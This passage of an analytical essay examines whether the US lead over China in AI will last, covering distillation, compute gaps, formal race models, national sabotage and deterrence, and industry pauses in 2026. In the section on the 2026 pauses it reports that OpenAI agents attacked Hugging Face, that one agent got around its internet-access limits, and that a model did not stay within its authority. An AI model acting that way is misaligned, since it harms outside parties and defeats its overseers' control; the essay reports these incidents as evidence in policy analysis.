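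Estimates of a lead also depend on which test is used. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it immediately topped Arena's coding ranking. Faster, Please! judged it about as good overall as Claude Opus 4.8, which was then less than two months old. But Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found it significantly weaker in cyber operations than the newest American models. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, said its GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* points out that this was only one measure of cyber ability and that nobody had independently verified the result. A developer can train a model to do well on a particular test, but this is harder to do for an index that combines more than fifty.

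Timing explains some of the rest, because the gap is smallest just after a strong Chinese release and grows again with the next American one. A "record low" in one month is therefore weak evidence of the trend. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag might grow to as much as nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on copying.

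Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people who say China is catching up often point to its electricity supply, its engineers or the popularity of its free models, none of which shows that it is closing the gap at the frontier. These things may still matter. JPMorganChase describes China as betting that wide adoption will eventually count for more than having the most capable model. If that bet succeeds, a seven-month lead at the frontier is worth less than it seems.

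### How followers catch up

American companies have no better model to learn from, so they increasingly rely on reinforcement learning. This now takes more than half of their compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Followers can avoid much of that computation through distillation, which means training on the leader's answers to large numbers of questions, including any visible reasoning. In one experiment, training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from the company's best model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

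Chinese developers seem to use distillation on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The White House had already accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American AI. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) replies that American companies also distil one another's models, and that distillation copies a model's behaviour without revealing its design or parameters.

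Distillation has limits. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition test. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 reached 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters reached only 28.9%. Epoch AI thinks distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but doubts that the saving is as much as tenfold. Even a tenfold saving would not fully offset Anthropic's lead in compute spending over the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much in 2025 as the two combined.

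ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* includes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how many months these savings are worth. The leading American developers have about sixteen times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, likewise thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

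These estimates support diffusion as an explanation, because the observed lead is only about half as long as the difference in compute would produce. But they rest on a few experiments, and other kinds of copying could explain some of the shortfall. ChinaTalk gives the example of specialised training data. The leading developers pay high prices for the newest data, and sellers often offer it for much less a few months later, so a follower can save money by waiting.

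Developers also learn from published research and from seeing that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. A follower that understood a new method at once would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

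Hiring spreads knowledge too, but it seems to help American developers more than Chinese ones. Prominent researchers have gone back to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But Qian reports that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese developers pay much less and have fewer chips for experiments.

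Theft could erase a lead much faster than any of these. A thief who copied a model's parameters would have the finished model without training it. Parrack therefore considers the American lead in models unreliable until developers can protect themselves against spying by foreign governments.

Chinese developers also get access to American chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is possible because American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. It also cites a criminal case in which prosecutors accused three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

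### Why falling costs help both sides

The compute needed for a given level of capability falls quickly, which helps leaders as well as followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more developers can reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where each developer can reach a higher level with the compute it already has.

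Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10. If better methods make each unit ten times as productive, the follower can train a model that previously only the leader could train. But the leader now has the equivalent of 1,000 old units, still ten times as much as the follower, so it can train a model that nobody could have built before.

Faster efficiency gains shorten the lead in time but don't close the gap in compute. Even at the 60-fold yearly gain that MIRI considers possible, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would need about eight months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader would have advanced further in that time.

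Falling costs also explain why a dangerous or valuable capability can be rare at first and common soon after. The developer with the most compute will usually find it first, and others will be able to afford it later. The leader's advantage in that capability is therefore temporary, unless the rewards depend on how developers rank against each other.

Epoch AI's essay also argues that copying helps a follower catch up only if the follower gains more from it than the leader does. New ideas usually flow both ways. For example, DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and American developers can read them. Distillation favors followers because the leader has no stronger model to imitate, so it is the best explanation for how developers with little compute have stayed so close.

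### What the public scores leave out

Rankings of released models miss those that leading developers keep private. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models uses public release dates, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead, which would bring it to roughly nine months. This is one writer's personal estimate, which nobody outside the companies can properly check.

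Followers cannot distil a model they cannot use. American developers have also begun to protect the models they release, by hiding the full reasoning and looking for accounts that try to extract it. Anthropic says its early measures reduced the data distillers collected by 90–99%, and they might reduce its revenue by 5–7%. It expects attackers to find ways around these measures. Chinese resellers already offer access through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their users' questions and answers as training data. Hiding the reasoning gives less protection in programming, because customers have to see the code the model writes and can test whether it works.

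If distillation is worth half a year and these defences hold, the lag should start to grow in 2027. That would be a much better test of diffusion than the current figures.

### The American advantage in compute

Estimates of the gap in compute differ more than estimates of the lag in models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of total capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about six to one. Parrack estimates nine to one in late 2026. The Institute for Progress's ratio of sixteen to one compares the leading developers and includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The estimates differ partly because RAND compares countries and the Institute for Progress compares companies, so these figures do not show how fast the gap has grown.

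Several forecasts expect the compute gap between the US and China to grow. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects China's main chipmaker, SMIC, to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. In April 2026, Epoch AI weakly guessed that the overall compute gap had not changed much up to then, which would help explain why the lag in models had not changed much either.

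More compute could eventually produce a longer lead by speeding up research. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer, with 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, might do research 1.9 times faster. At that rate, if they started level and neither copied the other, they would be almost six months apart after a year and more than eleven months apart after two. The Chinese lag has not grown like this. Copying may have cancelled the difference, or compute may speed up research less than Parrack thinks. The American compute advantage may also have been smaller in earlier years.

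The United States also has more compute, an advantage that model scores do not measure. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. If China had one unit of compute and used half of it for research, an American developer could match that research with half a unit. The United States would then have 8.5 units for everything else, 17 times what China would have left. Parrack regards this multiyear lead in compute, rather than the few months' lead in models, as the real American advantage. But it is an advantage in quantity, and it depends on having useful work for the extra copies.

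### Could policy lengthen the lead?

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To do so, they would have to stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres and restrict distillation. In its favourable scenario, China does not match the major American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the unfavourable one, governments leave the loopholes open, Chinese models stay only a few months behind, and China gains an overall advantage by putting them to use faster.

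Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because they would weaken Chinese competitors that sell cheaper models trained partly on the answers of Anthropic's models. That is a reason to check its figures. The lower end of its range passes a rough check, since the Institute for Progress expects a lead of about 13 months without distillation. By the same conversion, however, a lead of 24 months would require about 170 times China's compute, unless AI had also begun to speed up American research considerably.

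Anthropic writes of "locking in" this lead, but its scenario falls short of the lock-in described in premise 3, because China still reaches the American level of 2028 a year or two later and the lead lasts only as long as the controls work. Anthropic also says that the competition has no finish line. It comes closer to premise 3 when it predicts that an advantage in compute will produce better algorithms and then a durable lead. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the wider belief in Washington that an American lead in chips, cloud computing and research can become permanent.

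### Before AI does the research

All of these leads occurred while people still directed most AI research. Premise 3 concerns what happens after AI takes over that work, and no developer is known to have reached that point. The short and stable leads are therefore good evidence that lock-in has not already begun, but only weak evidence about what happens later.

Some of the ways followers catch up might stop working. If the leader kept its best model private, followers could not distil it or learn from its release what was possible. Public rankings might hardly change while the real gap grew. But a stolen copy of the leader's model would be more useful to followers than it is now.

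The length of the lead when software progress starts to accelerate could matter a great deal. In Eth and Davidson's eight-month example, a follower seven months behind would start after the leader's software had doubled seven times. A follower seven weeks behind would start before the leader had finished its first doubling, which takes two months. So far, China's position looks more like the first case, and that of the leading American companies more like the second.

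## Racing when everyone shares the danger

According to Premise 4, competitors who expect a permanent winner will escalate. For companies, that mostly means spending more and taking less care. But a catastrophe would destroy the careless company's profits along with everyone else's, so even a selfish company has some reason to be careful. Several formal models include this trade-off between the prize and the shared danger. In them, companies can rationally race towards a disaster they all want to avoid, but only under certain conditions.

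### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

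A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e = 0, the teams don't care who wins. If e = 1, they consider losing as bad as a disaster, and the race is winner-take-all in the strictest sense.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

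s = μ/(en)

If this is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. More teams and more enmity make everyone less careful. A larger μ makes them more careful, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

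| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous here because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. If every team knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety level equals the gap between the top two teams divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The winner of a close race therefore takes almost no precautions.

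Adding teams can lower the risk. When μ = 4, e = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams but 4.0% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

Companies also have limited resources to divide between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a critical market size above which companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. This is close to Tan's "suicide region". The paper also finds that splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed, so mergers can sometimes reduce the danger.

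In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to what the others do. The model therefore can't show whether rivals could restrain one another, and most proposals for slowing down rely on that restraint.

### How much danger makes companies slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Each develops at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Safety, which includes safety research and institutions' preparations, advances by itself at a constant speed g, below 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within what safety can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits.

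A company's profits grow at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrink at rate β when its rival does, with α greater than β. The outcome depends on how the hazard, the rate at which disasters strike if the companies race, compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the companies get if both race instead of both keeping pace with safety. If the hazard is below it, both do better by racing, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. The upper cutoff is the growth the leader gives up if it alone slows to the speed of safety. If the hazard is above it, the leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows, so constant racing is not an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

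Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, safety advances at half of full speed, and the hazard doesn't depend on how far the companies get ahead of safety. The cutoffs are then 5% and 10% a year. Two companies facing a 4% annual risk of losing everything would race. This would be the right choice for their profits, but they ignore any harm to other people. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took some of that harm into account.

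If the hazard is between 5% and 10%, both companies would be better off if both paced, but neither can achieve that by slowing down alone. Each could promise to pace for as long as the other does and to race forever if the other stops. The threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium. In this range, the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other, so one pair of companies could pace while another, equally greedy pair races.

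In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the leader gives up its advantage by eventually slowing down or pausing while the follower develops at full speed until it catches up. If the companies have already gone too far beyond what safety can handle, the leader does not wait at all, because it would lose too much growth and remain in danger for too long. An agreement to pace could therefore come too late to work.

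Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals can see only a company's released models, the company can race undetected until it releases the results. With a six-month release delay and the numbers above, it would gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed development before its rival noticed. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with a discount rate of 15% a year, pacing can last despite delays of up to about five months if the hazard is 5.2%, and up to about two years if it is 6%. In this example, the current practice of keeping models private for months would undermine pacing only if the hazard were barely above the lower cutoff.

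Both companies in the model also know the hazard, whereas real executives disagree widely about it. A company that estimates the hazard at 2% a year will race whatever its rival does, and a rival that estimates it at 8% will know this.

### Waiting for the other side to stop

A company might instead have to decide when to stop for good. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this choice for two companies when the danger comes from developing new technology, not from using what already exists. Once both companies stop, they keep their profits and the danger ends. Until then, each compares how fast further progress would raise its profits with the danger, which rises as the technology advances.

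In one example, better technology raises profits at a rate of 0.3 whoever is ahead. The companies stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 if they split the market equally regardless of their technology, but they may continue until it reaches 0.8 if being ahead also wins market share. This limit rises as market share depends more on who is ahead, and a strictly winner-take-all market would have no limit. This result is the clearest support for premise 4 in any of these models.

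But 0.8 is an upper bound, and companies may stop well below it. If market share depends very strongly on who is ahead, one company may drop out early. The other then has a comfortable lead and less to gain from taking further risks.

The limit holds because each company can see immediately when the other stops, and at the limit each would want to stop if its rival did. Each therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping, so neither has to go further.

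If news of a stop arrives late, the company that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps developing, and the danger continues. When the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and a disaster is then certain to happen eventually. For example, if a company's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 10%, the discount rate is 15% and the hazard is 25%, the average delay would have to exceed five years, so a few months of secrecy would not be enough.

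Shorter delays in learning that a rival has stopped produce a war of attrition, in which holding out harms both companies but each wants the other to stop first. The company that stops second has advanced further, so each waits for confirmation that the other has stopped. The reward for waiting is only the progress made before the news arrives, while the danger to both continues the whole time. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under some conditions, the companies overshoot the limit by an average amount roughly proportional to the delay when the delay is short.

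Distrust does more harm than delays in getting news. Suppose each company thinks its rival might be a fanatic that will never stop. With the numbers above and an average delay of six months, if each company sees less than about a 36% chance that the other would ever stop, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. If each puts that chance at 80%, two companies that are in fact willing to stop have at most a 2% chance of racing forever.

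Better monitoring doesn't always help companies that distrust each other. When companies learn sooner whether a rival has stopped, they lose less by stopping first, but they also lose less by waiting to see whether the other company stops. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the companies trust each other just enough to stop at the same time. Somewhat faster news destroys this equilibrium, and only much faster news makes stopping first worthwhile. Information can also be dangerous in Armstrong's model, but there the teams learn about one another's abilities rather than whether a rival has stopped.

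If the danger remains after companies stop, for example because existing systems could still cause a disaster, a company faces it whether or not it stops. The company therefore considers only how much further progress would add to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that a severe but constant danger would not stop the race. A higher level of background danger could even prolong it, because the companies would have less future profit to protect.

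### How strong the contest has to be

The theoretical models identify the conditions under which companies race, but don't estimate how fast they would go. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three companies with illustrative numbers. They compete during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes 5% of its compute to safety and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

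Slower development gives safety research more time but also keeps each intermediate system in use for longer. In Gan's main case, the first effect is larger, so delay reduces the danger. A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all three.

The company that arrives first does not automatically win. Company n wins the commercial prize with probability

pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / Σ e^(−κTₘ)

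where Tₙ is its arrival time in months, and the sum runs over all three companies. The number κ measures how much an early arrival helps. Gan's value is 0.075, which gives a company that arrives a year before two equal rivals a 55% chance of winning. The contest is therefore much milder than winner-take-all, which would require a very large κ.

A company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by enough. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly hazard added up over the takeoff period. For N racing companies, the reduction from a month's delay has to be at least

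Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%) and π is the prize's share of the companies' total value (50%). The first term is 0.75%, because each company bears only a third of the danger its research creates and so demands three times the reduction. The second term is 7.5%, and it comes from the contest for the prize. A racing company therefore requires a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points. A common rule that set one research share for all three would accept the delay for 0.25 points, because delaying everyone equally doesn't change who wins.

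| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Shared danger only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the "prize contest only" row, each company counts all the danger that its own research creates. In the "shared danger only" row, each company counts a third of that danger, but speed does not affect who wins the prize.

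Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes companies count all the danger they create, removing the contest closes only 39%. The average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the ignored danger multiply each other's effects. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight as it otherwise would.

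The 75% danger is an assumption that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and then chooses κ to make this their best choice. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if companies raced this fast despite so much danger. Its percentages are not evidence that the prize causes real companies to race.

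Companies might instead race because they think the danger is small. With an assumed danger of 25%, the contest explains 44% of the difference on average. Below about 11.8%, impatience and disregard for others' losses are enough in the model to push companies past the assumed speed without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5–10% for very bad outcomes, although these do not assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than Gan's figure. Fudenberg and Koh also find that companies race when the danger is low. A fast race is therefore weak evidence that executives expect the winner to take everything.

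A stronger contest would not speed up Gan's race by much. Doubling κ makes companies devote 95% of their compute to capability research, the maximum, but shortens the takeoff only from 18 months to 14.6. Halving κ lengthens it to 29 months and lowers the risk to 49%. The number of rivals has a similar effect. Two companies would take about 28 months and face a 53% risk, while four or five would take 14.6 months and face an 81% risk.

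The common rule in the table is also extreme, since it would nearly end capability research for almost six years. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best takeoff period would last 30 months and the risk would still be 47%. Gan leaves out income from customers and competition from abroad, both of which could change how much companies are willing to slow down.

### The pauses of 2026

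Executives have described their position much as it appears in these models. Fudenberg and Koh report that when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, he replied "I think so". Amodei agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him.

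Such statements are easy to make, and critics quoted by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. Gan's model gives this suspicion some support, because the common rule maximises the companies' joint value rather than their customers' welfare, and it leaves every company's chance of winning unchanged.

Some companies paused part of their AI training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in August on models it planned to deploy, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's riskier training environments. In September, another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet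 access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority.

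The 2026 pauses count against the most extreme version of premise 4, in which a company would rather release an unsafe system than let a rival go first. They are much weaker evidence for Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which companies slow down because the frontier has moved ahead of safety and keep to that pace as long as their rivals do. The companies paused after failures in their own systems, and their announcements did not make the pauses conditional on what rivals did.

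The failures also posed a greater threat to the companies that caused them than to their competitors. A model that exceeds its authority can drive away customers and bring lawsuits, so OpenAI had a self-interested reason to hold its model back. The race models in this section concern a harder case, in which a company would have to give up an advantage to reduce a danger that mostly falls on others.

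The pauses also did little to weaken the companies' positions in the race. By Gan's formula, a company that arrives two weeks after two equal rivals has a 32.6% chance of winning instead of 33.3%. OpenAI kept first place after its August pause, since GPT-6 Astra came out in early September with the highest score so far on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger setback, but OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by the end of November. In the same month, the biggest builders of data centres were still planning to spend more.

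A long pause by one company would be a much better test, and Gan's model offers a possible reason none has tried it. Suppose one company cuts its capability research to the share allowed under the common rule. Its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. The restrained company would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%.

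### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models and a team to check that the controls work, to appoint an independent outside auditor, and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

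Gan concludes that the audits will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from arriving early. They could make it safer, though companies would probably offset some of the benefit by going faster. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, racing companies would spend all the rest on capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4.1%. The 21-point reduction without a speed rule is still large, and slightly more than one company could achieve by nearly stopping its own capability research. It is unknown whether the audits would lead companies to spend that much more on safety.

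A joint limit on speed would also face a legal obstacle that safety audits mostly avoid. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint promise to slow AI development could look like such an agreement. Lawyers have already warned that the signatories' regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A limit set by law would avoid this problem, but the accord mentions legislation only as a possible way to make its four layers of controls binding.

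The auditors could still help with pacing by reducing secrecy. In September, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Fudenberg and Koh point to such evaluators as a way to reveal progress before a model's release, so that a company could not race in private for months. However, rivals would have to learn what the evaluators found, and the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results.

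## How fear of losing drives states to escalate

A government can bind its own companies by law, but nobody can enforce a promise between great powers. A state that falls behind can also cut off a rival's supplies, sabotage its projects or go to war. If premise 4 holds for states, escalation could do far more damage than overspending or carelessness.

### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

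War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to treat its rival fairly, but it may have no reason to keep the promise later. So the rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

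Suppose a leader and a follower dispute a stake worth 100. The winner of a war gets everything, but fighting takes 20 from each side. They are equally strong today, so each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from an immediate war. If the follower waits, they avoid war and later divide the stake according to their strength at that time.

- If the leader's chance of winning a war rises from 50% to 60%, the follower gets 40 by waiting, so it waits.
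- If the leader's chance rises to 90%, the follower gets only 10 by waiting, so it does better by attacking now.

The tipping point is a shift of 20 percentage points, where the follower's loss from waiting equals the cost of war.

To avoid the attack, the leader could promise the follower 35 and keep 65, which is more than the 30 it expects from a war today. But once its chance of winning reaches 90%, a war would bring it 90 − 20 = 70, so it would do better by breaking the promise. The follower can foresee this, so it has no reason to accept.

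Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and fast. A rising state can compensate a declining one for each small loss if power shifts slowly, but it may be unable to offer enough in time if power shifts all at once.

The follower also has to believe the shift is coming. If it sees only a 30% chance that the leader will reach 90%, and otherwise expects to stay equal, waiting is worth 38 and it does not attack. In this example, it attacks only if it thinks the chance is above 50%.

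Fearon's other main answer was that states may disagree about their strength and have reasons to hide it. If each side thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects 55 from a war, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already compromised its computers.

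### Would AI shift power enough?

States might fight over AI either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival, as Burdette and Demelash note in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The second motive arises from the commitment problem. If the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all others, the shift in power would be about as large and fast as any in history.

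Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this to turn the case for racing against itself. If superintelligence would be decisive, a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to stop the leader before it succeeded. They see only three ways for the leader to avoid a serious risk of war:

- The rival has not understood what superintelligence could do. But then the rival is not racing either, and the leader has no need to hurry.
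- The leader keeps its project secret, which is difficult when the project needs enormous data centres.
- The rival expects to win. This requires a very close race, which leaves the leader no time to spend on safety.

This risk also counts against proposals to build a lead and then use it to proceed more cautiously, since a lead long enough to be useful might provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who were behind regularly turned to military conflict. This is weak evidence, because the players did not risk being killed.

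Nuclear weapons make an attack much less attractive. If the damage to each side from war exceeded 50 in the earlier example, attacking would be worse for the follower than giving up the entire stake. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. But the authors note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

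States sometimes show restraint too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. American leaders accepted a shift in power they disliked, though a few Chinese bombs threatened them far less than a rival's decisive advantage would.

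Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power as much as advocates of racing fear it would. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection, he argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the commitment problem is much weaker. Rendall and colleagues reply that mistaken fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

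### Deterrence by sabotage

A state loses less by sabotaging a rival than by going to war to stop it. In the example where the leader's chance rises to 90%, suppose the follower loses 5 by attempting sabotage, which has an even chance of preventing the shift. The follower then expects 25, compared with 10 if it does nothing. But sabotage could start a war. If the follower would lose another 60 in that war, sabotage is better than doing nothing only when the chance of starting one is below 25%.

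Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the option of disabling a rival's AI project already restrains the great powers. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would feel threatened whether it succeeded or lost control of the system, so they would disable the project. A state that expects this has little reason to try. Rivals could escalate from spying to covert interference, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

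If MAIM worked, states that still wanted superintelligence would stop short of it because their rivals would not let them go further. But the compute race could continue. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a country's power to depend partly on how many AI chips it has, and they want the United States to make more of its own.

Critics have raised several objections, and *Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates some of them.

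A state may not recognise a rival's bid for dominance, because the same data centres train new models and serve ordinary customers. As AI took over more of Anthropic's research during 2026, there was no obvious moment at which a rival should have acted. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on which actions would provoke which responses, and to use inspections to tell dangerous projects from everyday services. They suggest that AI systems could carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complies, so that no human inspector sees the site's secrets. Both the agreement and the inspections would require cooperation that rivals have not yet achieved.

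A project might also be hidden, protected or spread over many places. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and be vulnerable during construction. This is a good answer for one huge site, but it is less convincing for a software explosion inside existing data centres.

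Sabotage may only delay a rival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists three precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear research, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. North Korea has nuclear weapons despite the operations against it. All three targets were either already at war with the saboteur or far weaker than it, so these cases provide little evidence of how China or the United States would respond. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that the standoff would be temporary. They hope states will use the time to set up verification, so that they can later develop more capable AI without provoking an attack.

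The most serious danger is that sabotage leads to war. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyber operations, which they expect to cause little diplomatic damage, and consider physical attacks probably unnecessary. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities. But covert sabotage can fail to deter, because a victim that thinks its training run failed by accident learns nothing about its rival's resolve and will probably try again. To deter, a state has to make its willingness to act known, which also makes it harder for the other side to leave an attack unanswered.

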